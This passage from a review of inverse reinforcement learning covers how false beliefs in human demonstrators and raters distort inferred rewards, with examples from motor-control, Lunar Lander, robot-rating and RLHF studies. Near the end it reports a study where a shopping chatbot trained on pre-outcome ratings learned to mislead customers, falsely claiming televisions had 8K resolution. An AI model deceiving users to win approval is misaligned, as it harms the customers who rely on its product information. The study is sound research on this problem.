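All these simulated demonstrators watch the robot go the wrong way and never change their minds, but real people would surely notice. A demonstrator who began 99% sure of the wrong layout and updated by the rules of probability would come to favour the right one after 15 presses on average, even if the robot moved opposite to the button 30% of the time.

Experiments on reversed controls mostly support this objection. In Gastrock, ’t Hart and Henriques (2024), *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning*, 32 people moved a stylus on a tablet while a screen showed their hand movements in mirror image. They learned to compensate within 90 reaches, although they were slow to start each movement and differed a lot from one another. The half who had received an explanation and a strategy compensated almost at once. In an online version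 with 63 people, the learning lasted at least three days.

Other reversals take longer to learn. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, mirrored the cursor's movement about a diagonal, which swaps horizontal and vertical much as Gong and Zhang's "rotated" belief does. Over a one-day session, the ten people in this group showed no clear improvement in the initial direction of their reaches for a target, though they did better than if they had ignored the reversal. They improved more clearly when following a moving target. The task is difficult partly because the automatic process that normally corrects our aim can adjust it in the wrong direction under a mirror reversal, making errors worse.

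*Why axis inversion?* (Corbett and Munneke, 2025) reviews similar cases outside the laboratory. In keyhole surgery, the tip of an instrument moves opposite to the surgeon's hand, and novices get used to this quickly. When the camera also faces the surgeon, so that the picture is reversed left to right and top to bottom, learning takes much longer. Three trainees who assisted in operations with this view needed 30 to 40 procedures to become competent.

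People also carry expectations from one device to the next. Gamers differ on whether pushing the stick up should tilt the view up or down. *Sensorimotor Challenges in Minimally Invasive Surgery* reports that flipping the image to cancel the reversed motion of surgical instruments helps novices, while experienced surgeons do better with the usual view. A surgeon who has mastered a reversed instrument could therefore be wrong at first about which way an unreversed one will move.

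Skilled performance does not prove that someone understands the controls. Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024), in *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, had people steer a cursor around a grid with three keys that moved it in unintuitive directions. One group of 16 practised a single route for 260 trials, and another practised four. By the end of training, both did equally well. With new targets, the single-route group got much worse, and the other group did not. The single-route group had probably memorised key presses more than learned what the keys did. An inverse reinforcement learner that observed only the practised route would have had no evidence that the group's beliefs about the keys were wrong.

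A demonstrator who never notices reversed buttons is an extreme case, at least when they can see what each press does. Reddy and colleagues defend the assumption that beliefs stay fixed for people who have had some practice with a robot but still find it hard to control. Demonstrations from someone who starts out confused and gradually improves may be a more common problem.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

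*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning, on a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward square was worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward combinations, and the inference algorithm initially gave each a probability of 4%. The demonstrators began by treating all actions as equally good and updated their estimates of each action's value after every attempt.

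One learner assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed and noisily rational, when the demonstrator was in fact still learning. After watching 181 attempts, it gave the true reward a probability of just over 4%, so it had learned almost nothing about the reward. Treating a demonstrator with fixed behaviour as one who was still learning gave about equally bad results.

Modelling the demonstrator's learning helped even when the details were wrong. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, from 0 to 1, that sets how far a demonstrator learns from the final outcome of an attempt instead of from step-by-step estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, reward inference using any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. A probability of 20% is five times the starting value, but it still leaves most of the probability on wrong rewards. Only the most extreme mismatches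 did as badly as assuming fixed behaviour.

These demonstrators didn't know what the controls did, whereas someone with reversed buttons has a false belief about them and starts by confidently going the wrong way. That person's early attempts would probably mislead a learner more than random ones do. Even in the simulation, the earliest attempts were the worst for a learner that assumed fixed behaviour, and inference improved as the demonstrator did. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them.

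Discarding a demonstrator's practice attempts may throw away the best evidence of what they want, if the learner can model how they learn. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two actions without knowing which is more likely to produce an apple and which a banana. If the person gets a banana and then switches, they probably wanted an apple. This inference works even when both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, although the choices of someone who knew the odds would then reveal nothing. Similarly, if the demonstrator in the corridor with reversed buttons sends the robot left and then changes buttons, the change shows that they didn't want to go left. A learner that assumes the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change has to treat either the first press or the later ones as random error.

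Two other methods use changes in behaviour as evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that best explains how the demonstrator's policy shifts from one stage to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) first estimates the changing policies from the observed actions and then infers the reward, which it recovered in simple motion-planning problems. But both assume that the demonstrator learns as artificial agents do, in small steps that each raise the expected reward, which doesn't describe a person who suddenly realises that the buttons are reversed.

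*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a neural network to predict how people's beliefs about a robot arm change, using the first attempts of 12 people who were steering the arm towards known goals. The arm then used these predictions to teach ten other people how it moved, by adjusting their commands. At first it exaggerated its drift to one side, which made the drift easier to notice, and people steered it better than when they learned alone. The study shows that a robot can help correct an operator's beliefs, but because the goals were known, it doesn't test whether a learner could infer an unknown goal at the same time.

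## Gravity, inertia and engine power misjudged

People who know which way each key moves a machine can still misjudge how it will respond. Suppose a demonstrator uses left and right keys to move a mass along a frictionless line from 0 to a target at 3. They think the keys set the mass's velocity, so that each press moves it one place and it stops when they let go. In fact, each press changes the velocity by 1, and the mass keeps that velocity until the next press. At each step, the position x becomes x + v and the velocity v becomes v + u, where u is +1 for the right key, −1 for the left key and 0 for no press.

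The demonstrator presses right until the mass reaches 3, lets go there, and presses left whenever the mass is past it.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Velocity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Press | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

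The mass is moving at 3 places per step when it reaches the target, so it overshoots and doesn't turn round until 12. If the demonstrator continues this way, the swings get bigger, and the mass next turns round at −13 and then at 36. Someone who knew the physics could bring the mass to rest on the target in four steps by pressing right once, waiting two steps and pressing left once.

The coarse time steps cause some of the overshoot, because a press changes the velocity immediately but the position only a step later. With very short steps, the mass would first reverse direction at about 6, twice the distance to the target.

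### A goal nine places too far away

The learner has a correct model of the physics and assumes that the demonstrator does too. The first seven presses in the table, counting the pause at step 3 as one, are the fastest way to bring the mass to rest at 12. If the recording ends there, the learner can infer a goal at 12 that fits the recording perfectly. A robot with that reward would stop the mass nine places past the target.

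If the recording continues, the eighth press counts against this explanation, because someone who wanted the mass at 12 would have left it there. But the mass spends six of the eleven steps in the table at 9 or beyond, and only one at 3, so a learner that assumes reward depends only on position, and treats some presses as random errors, may still infer a goal near 12. A longer recording makes the demonstrator seem to keep changing their mind, since each later swing is also the fastest possible trip between its two turning points.

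A learner with a feature for speed may infer that the demonstrator likes going fast. The mass's speeds over these eleven steps sum to 18, while an informed demonstrator who stopped at the target would accumulate only 3, so maximum-entropy IRL would raise the feature's weight. A robot that uses the resulting reward elsewhere may rush through tasks the demonstrator would have preferred to do slowly.

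If the reward can depend on key presses, the learner can explain a recording of any length by inferring that the demonstrator enjoys pressing whichever key points towards position 3. A press doesn't change where the mass will be one step later, so the learner has to put the demonstrator's reason for pressing into the reward. This reward identifies the right place, but a robot that maximises it will keep swinging past 3, as the demonstrator did.

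### The same mistake in two dimensions

Reddy and colleagues simulated this error in a 1-by-1 square, where the demonstrator moved a point mass with four arrow keys. Each key changed the mass's velocity by 0.01, but the demonstrator acted as if there were no inertia and the keys set the velocity directly. A run ended when the mass came within 0.02 of the target or left the square, or after 200 steps.

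The mass either oscillated around the target or left the square. The arithmetic for the line explains why it could leave so easily. If the mass starts level with the target and 0.4 to its left, it jumps from 0.04 short of the target to 0.05 past it, and neither position is close enough to count as reaching it. It would then turn round 0.6 beyond the target, outside the square.

The researchers gave their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 known targets. It estimated the following beliefs, which were the same for horizontal and vertical movement.

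| | True value | Estimated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the velocity that carries over to the next step | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect of a key on position | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of a key on velocity | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the current velocity on position | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows describe the false belief the researchers built into the demonstrator. The last row matches the real physics, which Reddy and colleagues say is consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. Taken literally, the estimated belief is that a moving mass coasts for one step and then stops.

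The researchers used their estimate of the demonstrator's belief about inertia to work out where the demonstrator expected each press to take the mass, then replaced the press with one that would actually take it there. With this help, the mass tended to go straight to the target. The experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a false belief about inertia when the targets are known, but it didn't test whether a learner could infer an unknown target.

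### Landing as if the game were slower

Reddy and colleagues then studied twelve real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

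Without assistance, people often crashed, and they seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. To estimate their beliefs, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of seven physical settings, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for those under which people's actions made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The best estimate of it was slower than the real speed, so people's actions would have worked better in a slower game.

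As with the point mass, the assistance replaced each action with the one whose result came closest to what the player expected. With this help, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated their experience on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average without assistance | Average with assistance |
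|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The difference was statistically significant for every statement in the table except the first. Without assistance, people mostly accepted that the game had carried out their actions, but not that it had carried out the actions they intended. One would expect this if their presses had effects they didn't foresee.

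The lander study measured assistance, not reward inference. The researchers already knew where each player was supposed to land, and they used this to estimate the player's beliefs. A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues suggested adding a task with a different objective, such as hovering, to test whether the estimated beliefs would help a learner infer what people wanted. If a learner assumed that these players understood the game and could adjust the penalty for crashing, it would probably explain their many crashes by inferring that they didn't mind crashing very much.

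### Where the landing pad seems to be

Hong and colleagues tested reward inference in a version of *Lunar Lander* where the learner has to infer the landing pad's horizontal position, which can be anywhere across the screen. The researchers first trained an expert policy that could land on a pad in any position. The learner assumed that the pilot flew like this expert, and looked for the pad position that made the pilot's actions most likely.

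The first pilots were simulated and had false beliefs about how much sideways acceleration a unit of engine power produced. Each was nearly optimal for the engine it believed it had. The researchers used three pad positions and gave the learner 10,000 observations at a time. As the belief got worse, the pilots' behaviour moved further from the expert's and the error in the inferred pad position grew. The error in the inferred value of the goal had grown in the same way in their grid experiment.

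Hong and colleagues report the size of the error but not its direction, which has to be worked out. Suppose a pilot thinks the engine is 25% stronger than it is. A planned series of sideways burns will move the lander only 80% as far as the pilot expects. If the pad is 0.30 of the screen's width to the right of the starting point, the lander will come down at 0.24. A learner that assumes the pilot knew the engine's strength should therefore infer a pad too close to the start. If the pilot instead underestimates the engine's strength, the lander should overshoot and the inferred pad should be too far away.

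This is a simplification, because a pilot can see the lander falling short and fire the engine again. The learner also evaluates each action separately, and the same false belief can bias its inferences in opposite directions. If a burn towards the pad is too weak, the learner infers that the pilot is aiming for a nearer pad, but if a braking burn is too weak, it infers that the pilot wants to go further. The first effect probably dominates when the lander ends up short of the pad.

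The paper is inconsistent about which pilots fall short. Its main text says that pilots use too little power when they overestimate the acceleration a unit of power produces, which agrees with this arithmetic. Its appendix says that pilots fall short when they underestimate the acceleration, which would normally make them use too much power. This inconsistency doesn't affect the reported link between the size of the belief error and the size of the reward error, but the paper can't establish whether overestimating or underestimating the acceleration makes pilots fall short.

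Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls, and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The policy often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. They attribute this to people failing to account properly for gravity. For example, a pilot who thinks gravity is 20% weaker than it is will expect a free fall to last 12% longer than it does. If that pilot drifts sideways at a speed chosen to reach the pad just in time, the lander will hit the ground having covered only 89% of the sideways distance.

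By the same reasoning, a learner that assumes these pilots are experts should place the pad too close to the middle of the screen, where they start. If the pad is in the middle, stopping short can't shift the learner's estimate much. Again, the paper reports only the size of the error, not its direction. The error fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the expert policy in the learner's model with the cloned human policy.

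That result is encouraging, but the best model in this test was the policy that had produced the data. Nobody would have such a model when inferring an unknown reward from a new person. The result also doesn't depend on why people crashed, because the cloned policy copies their actions without modelling their beliefs. The researchers found a similar link between behaviour and reward error with simulated pilots who had not finished learning to fly.

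### A slow reaction can look the same

Both lander studies attribute people's crashes to a misunderstanding of physics, but players may understand the physics and react too late. On the line, either cause can produce the same presses.

A second demonstrator could also want the mass at 3 and know about inertia, but always respond to the mass's position and velocity from two steps earlier. This person speeds up if the mass could still stop without passing the target, coasts if speeding up would take it too far, and brakes if even coasting would. At first they see a stationary mass and press right three times. By the time they see it moving, it has already reached the target. Their presses match every press in the table and the first demonstrator's first 23 presses. At the 24th, the second demonstrator starts to brake while the first is still pressing right.

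A learner that allows for either the false belief or the delay will infer the correct target from those 23 presses, even if it chooses the wrong explanation. But the two explanations lead to different predictions for a game that waits for each press. There, the demonstrator with the delay would stop the mass on the target after four steps, while the one with the false belief would send it to 12 again.

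The estimate of a slower game in Reddy and colleagues' study therefore fits both explanations, because people who always act late will play as if they had more time than they do. The success of the assistance doesn't rule out late action, since it reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which gave people more time to respond. With assistance, people went from 18 actions a minute to 84, so they could press keys much faster than they had been doing, but they may previously have lacked time to decide what to press or wrongly thought that fewer presses were enough.

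Another reviewer of the paper raised a similar concern about the grid experiment with scrambled buttons, asking whether people who knew the controls might make mistakes only because they had to choose quickly. The demonstrators in that experiment were simulated, so the concern applies better to the lander game, which people played. Reddy and colleagues mention the game's fast pace as one cause of the crashes. They also point out that people may know the real dynamics but use a simplified version because the real ones are too hard to plan with. Such people would answer questions about the physics correctly but still fly as if they had a false belief.

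Rawat and Rust also describe rational inattention, in which it takes effort for people to find out what state they are in, and they decide how much to look. A pilot who understands the engine correctly may still brake late because they rarely check the lander's speed.

Researchers can include delays in their models so that the delays don't distort the beliefs they estimate. *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control*, a 2025 study of driving, assumes that visual information reaches the driver late, that the sense of acceleration lags by about 17 milliseconds, and that information from the arms about the steering wheel arrives immediately. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (2025) reports that people with this movement disorder still had predictive control, but it acted later. A researcher who inferred their beliefs without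 allowing for this delay could mistake it for a false belief.

### What people say about motion and how they act on it

Reddy et al. and Hong et al. both cite a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green to support their choice of errors. The study found that people often ignored or underestimated inertia when judging how objects move. According to *Tangled Physics*, participants made striking errors when drawing the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum.

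That is evidence about what people draw, but the believed dynamics in IRL are the ones people use when they act. *Tangled Physics* also describes later work by Smith and colleagues, in which people saw an animated pendulum and moved a cup to catch the weight. They were much more accurate than the people who had drawn its path. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reviews research on the common belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. This belief affects how people predict and imagine a fall, but in one experiment it had no effect on when they moved to catch a falling ball. A learner that took its model of a person's beliefs from a questionnaire could therefore include an error that didn't affect the person's behaviour.

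But catching things is very familiar, and people may act on worse models when they use an unfamiliar machine. The closest human counterpart to the point mass is an experiment in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022). Participants saw a target appear briefly on a virtual plain and used a joystick to steer to where it had been. The joystick's behaviour varied between trials, from mostly setting the participant's velocity, as in a car on a normal road, to mostly setting their acceleration, as on ice. Participants got no feedback on how close they had come to the target.

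For a target at a given distance, people travelled further when the joystick controlled acceleration, so they had not fully adjusted to the greater inertia. The researchers explained this with a model in which people's estimate of the control dynamics was pulled towards a fixed expectation. When they recalculated each person's path using the estimated belief, the remaining errors no longer depended on the joystick's behaviour. The pull was strongest when participants sat in darkness and could only feel their platform move. When they could see the ground moving past, most judged the dynamics fairly well.

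Stavropoulos and colleagues also tested a rival model in which people had no beliefs about the dynamics and reversed the joystick at a certain distance from the target. In this model, the stopping point depended much more on the dynamics than it did in the experiment, and the joystick movements were unlike those of the participants. The study therefore gives good evidence that false beliefs about inertia can affect human steering, at least without feedback on the result. It didn't include reward inference, but a learner that assumed participants knew how the joystick worked would mistake the place where they stopped for the place they wanted to reach, and would put their goal further away on the icy trials.

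In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) separated false beliefs from delay more directly. Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets through a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded brain activity into movement. The monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial, usually in less than a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

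Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's commands and 133 to affect the other's. Their commands nevertheless pointed to the target most accurately from the cursor's current position. Late reactions would have been most accurate from where the cursor had been that long ago, so the monkeys must have been predicting its movement. The researchers then estimated what each monkey expected its brain activity to do to the cursor, assuming that the monkey always aimed straight for the target. On trials not used for the estimate, the difference between the expected and actual effects explained about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction.

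The result is strong evidence that skilled performers can have systematically wrong expectations about a device, even when they compensate for delay. But the researchers needed recordings from many neurons to find the mismatch. The method couldn't explain the errors when they applied it to the cursor's movements alone, and movements are normally all an inverse reinforcement learner has.

### Caution or a misjudged mass

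The details of a movement sometimes help to distinguish a false belief from a preference. Inverse optimal control, a close relative of IRL from control theory, infers the costs a person is trying to keep low, such as effort or jerkiness. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this approach assumes the movement is optimal for some criterion. If people misjudge the weight of their own arm, a method that uses the arm's real mass may therefore infer the wrong costs from their movements.

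Astronauts move more slowly in orbit, which could reflect either a change in what they value or a false belief. They might be moving cautiously to avoid losing their balance or hitting something. Or they might underestimate the mass of their arm because it no longer feels heavy, and so push it too weakly.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, a study of 12 astronauts on the China Space Station. The astronauts reached for targets on a tablet as quickly and accurately as they could, before, during and after their missions. The targets were in three directions, chosen because the arm is effectively heavier to move in some directions than in others.

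If the astronauts were being cautious, each reach should look like a normal one stretched out in time, with its top speed coming later. If they underestimated the mass of their arms, the first push should be too weak. The hand would then reach a lower top speed earlier than usual, and a second movement would have to cover the remaining distance.

The results mostly fit what the false belief would produce. In orbit, peak speed and peak acceleration fell, and both peaks came proportionally earlier in the movement in the two directions where the arm is effectively heavier. Corrective second movements became more common. The simulations also tested whether a higher penalty on effort could explain the slowing. It lowered the peaks, as observed, but made them come later. A learner fitted only to the duration of each reach could therefore attribute the slowing to caution, but one fitted to the whole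 movement would have trouble doing so.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the timing didn't shift in the third direction, so caution may still play some part. Weaker muscle tone in orbit could also have contributed to the weak first push, though it wouldn't easily explain why the effect depended on direction. The astronauts had been in space for at least three weeks before the tests, far longer than people usually need to adapt to a changed tool or a weight on the arm. The researchers suggest that the error lasts because the astronauts keep getting misleading sensory information about their mass. If so, the error is a false belief that practice alone may not correct.

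A learner can also estimate a person's preferences and beliefs together. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen, 2022) did this for people who used a mouse to follow a randomly moving blob. The model included the effort of moving, uncertainty about the blob's position, random variation in the hand's movements and the person's beliefs about how the blob moved. The blob had no tendency to keep going in the same direction, but two of the three participants moved as if it did. Someone with this belief tends to overshoot and then has to come back. For all three participants, the model that allowed for false beliefs predicted the movements better than the models that didn't.

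The task made it easier to separate costs from beliefs. Straub and colleagues knew that participants were trying to follow the blob, so they had to infer only how much effort counted against that goal. They also used simple linear equations for the motion, which made the inference manageable. Even so, they say that a person's apparent model may differ from the real one because of perception or limits on planning, as well as false beliefs. They don't claim that the two participants misunderstood the blob's motion.

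## Ratings of a robot whose abilities are misjudged

People's false beliefs can affect a reward even when they rate a robot's behavior instead of demonstrating a task. Gong and Zhang give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that handles most floors but tends to slip and get stuck on hardwood. It cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who knows about the problem would rate the run highly, but one who doesn't will probably mark the robot down for missing a room.

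Suppose the owner of a robot values a clean living room at 2 and having to rescue the robot when it gets stuck at −5. The owner thinks the robot would clean the room without trouble, so going in seems worth 2 and skipping the room seems worth 0. In fact, the robot gets stuck nine times in ten, so going in is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.3.

Gong and Zhang model a rating by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the rater would have chosen each of the robot's actions in the run, then multiplying it by the highest possible rating. A noisily rational owner with the false belief would have skipped the living room 12% of the time, so if that is the only real choice in the run, the owner gives 12% of the highest rating. An owner who knew about hardwood would give 99%.

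A learner that assumes the owner knows that the robot gets stuck has to explain the 12% through the reward. If it can adjust only the value of a clean living room, it infers 65 instead of 2. If it can adjust only the value of a stuck robot, it infers +2, as if the owner liked a stuck robot as much as a clean room. With either reward, the robot will drive into the living room and usually get stuck. The owner will at least see what the robot can't do, whereas the walker's robot never tried the ledge.

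Owners can also make the opposite mistake. If the robot is stuck in the living room but slowly cleans it, an owner who thinks it was designed to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating.

Ghosal and colleagues suggested that false beliefs would not affect comparisons of finished games. The vacuum cleaner's run was also finished, and the owner knew which rooms were clean, but the false belief still affected the rating. An owner who compared this run with one that ended with the robot stuck would probably choose correctly. But an owner rating a single run can compare it only with the run they imagined, in which the robot cleaned the living room.

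### A coffee robot in the rain

Gong and Zhang tested their method on real ratings of a robot that buys coffee at a café and takes it to someone's office. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee if it uses an umbrella while holding the cup. Some participants rated a humanoid and others a wheeled robot. The researchers expected people to judge the robots' abilities by their appearance, and they set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

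The study recruited 20 people for each robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. It excluded anyone who took less than three minutes or who failed to give the lowest rating to a run of random actions, included as a check, which left 12 people per robot. Before seeing any runs, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Humanoid | Wheeled robot | p-value |
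|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 3.58 | 2.92 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 3.67 | 2.83 | 0.027 |

People therefore expected more spills from the humanoid, which is the reverse of the truth, and they were more concerned about it getting wet.

Everyone then rated the same seven runs, whichever robot they had seen. The runs covered sunny and rainy days, with and without the umbrella, and with and without a spill. The researchers used only seven to give participants little chance to learn what the robot could really do. People who saw the humanoid gave low ratings when it went out in the rain without an umbrella or took one on a sunny day. People who saw the wheeled robot gave fewer low ratings.

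The researchers ran two learners on each person's ratings. The learner that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people were more concerned about the wheeled robot getting wet, the opposite of what they had said. GeReL, which estimates beliefs together with the reward, inferred that they were more concerned about the humanoid. It also inferred that people expected the humanoid to spill more, which matched their answers to the first question.

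### How a belief about spilling changes the apparent concern about rain

The two learners can disagree about rain because the umbrella keeps the robot dry but puts the coffee at risk, and a rater's opinion of it depends on both effects. The numbers in this table are invented, and a spilled coffee carries a penalty of 10.

| | Humanoid | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost of the robot getting wet | 6 | 4 |
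| Chance of a spill the rater believes in | 50% | 30% |
| Advantage of the umbrella, according to the rater | 6 − 5 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| True chance of a spill | 20% | 50% |
| Inferred cost of the robot getting wet | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Both raters think the umbrella is slightly better than getting wet, so they give it the same rating. The learner knows that the humanoid rarely spills. If the rater knew this too and still saw only a small advantage in the umbrella, they couldn't much mind the humanoid getting wet. The wheeled robot often spills, so a rater who knew this and still favoured the umbrella would have to mind rain a lot.

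The inferred concern about getting wet equals the real concern minus the overestimate of the spill risk times the penalty for a spill. The order of the two robots' inferred concerns reverses if the difference between the two belief errors, times the penalty for a spill, is larger than the real difference in concern. Gong and Zhang don't explain the reversal this way, and their survey didn't ask for probabilities. But participants had the two robots' spill risks in the wrong order, and that kind of error shifts the inferred concerns in the direction Gong and Zhang found.

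With the inferred costs in the table, the wheeled robot takes the umbrella whenever it rains, because it assigns a cost of 6 to getting wet and 5 to the risk of a spill. The robot should get wet, because that costs only 4 under the rater's real reward. The humanoid still makes the right choice, but if it had to carry a fuller cup with a 40% risk of spilling, it would leave the umbrella behind to avoid a cost of 4, although the rater would prefer it to stay dry.

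The study shows that this kind of reversal can occur with real ratings, but it is weak evidence about how often it does. It had only 12 people per robot, and both p-values are just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The "true" preference is one answer on a five-point scale, and answering that question may have influenced the later ratings. The study also reports no significance test for the inferred concerns. Seven ratings are very little data for estimating both a reward and a set of beliefs, so GeReL's success may have depended heavily on its prior assumptions.

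### What the robot will do next

Raters may also misjudge how well a robot will act after the part they see. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's choices, typically between two short clips. Standard RLHF methods assume that people choose the clip with more reward in it. Another model assumes that people judge each action by how good it would be if the agent acted perfectly afterwards.

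*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes instead that people judge an action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. In this model, the probability of choosing a clip is proportional to

exp( α Σ γ^t A_belief(s,a) )

where α sets how consistently people choose the clip they consider better. A_belief is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average, if the agent then behaves as the rater expects.

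The rater judges an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next, so a false belief about the agent's abilities has the same effect as a false belief about the ground. Suppose an agent can stop safely for 0 points or go on and either win 1 point or lose 1. A rater who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time values going on at 0.8 points. If the agent really wins 40% of the time, a learner that assumes the rater knows this, and can adjust only the value of winning, infers that a win is worth 3.5 points instead of 1, much as it overestimated the value of the goal beyond the lava.

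The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices by showing them videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same road for the same length of time. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could go wrong if the car made a mistake, and the other showed more cautious driving. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

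Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving than a randomly chosen person who saw the good driving about two times in three. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

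The random assignment makes it likely that the videos changed people's choices, but the exclusion of 44% of participants weakens this evidence. The videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about, so the remaining answers may not be comparable across groups.

Whether the change came through beliefs about the car is also less certain. After the videos, participants wrote about which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated how safe their answers made the car sound. The scores were lower in the group that saw the crash, so the video probably changed people's beliefs. But the researchers didn't test whether the people whose beliefs changed most also changed their choices most, a test Shaheen and colleagues ran for beliefs about slippery ground. Watching a crash may also have changed people's choices by making them mind crashes more.

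### Overrating and underrating an agent

The researchers then simulated what happens to an agent when its raters misjudge its abilities. The agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and it sometimes moved at random. Simulated raters compared routes using an assumed rate of random moves, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return the agent earned after training on their choices.

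| Rate the raters assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the other, where the true rate was 10%, raters who assumed the agent was perfect did better than those who were right about it.

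In these results, underrating a perfect agent lowered the return by 4.4 to 6.2 points. The largest loss from overrating an agent was about 3.6 points, when raters assumed a rate of 10% and the true rate was 50%. Assuming that a clumsy agent was perfect lowered the return by only 0.4 points at a true rate of 30% and 1.1 at 50%. The paper nevertheless emphasises the danger of overrating, because a clumsy agent then learns to walk along the cliff and often falls off. The agent learned directly from the comparisons without inferring a reward, so the table shows how much the false beliefs harmed its behaviour in this grid, not how wrong an inferred reward would have been.

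The researchers recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them examples of what it can currently do. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer people's choices by selecting which ones to show.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Sometimes the system that people are rating causes the false belief. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could get product information only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

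Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings that simulated customers gave before they knew the outcome, and the other half used one trained on ratings the customers gave after they had seen it.

| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
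| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A learner that treated the first ratings as a measure of what customers wanted would infer that both chatbots served them about equally well. This comparison is more convincing than the coffee study's because the researchers assigned the requirements, so they knew what participants were supposed to want.

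The vacuum cleaner's owner had a false belief before the robot did anything. Training on early ratings, by contrast, encouraged the chatbot to create false beliefs, because customers who wrongly expected a good purchase gave higher ratings. More training of this kind can therefore increase the error. In one of the researchers' examples, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

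### When the evaluator's values can be recovered

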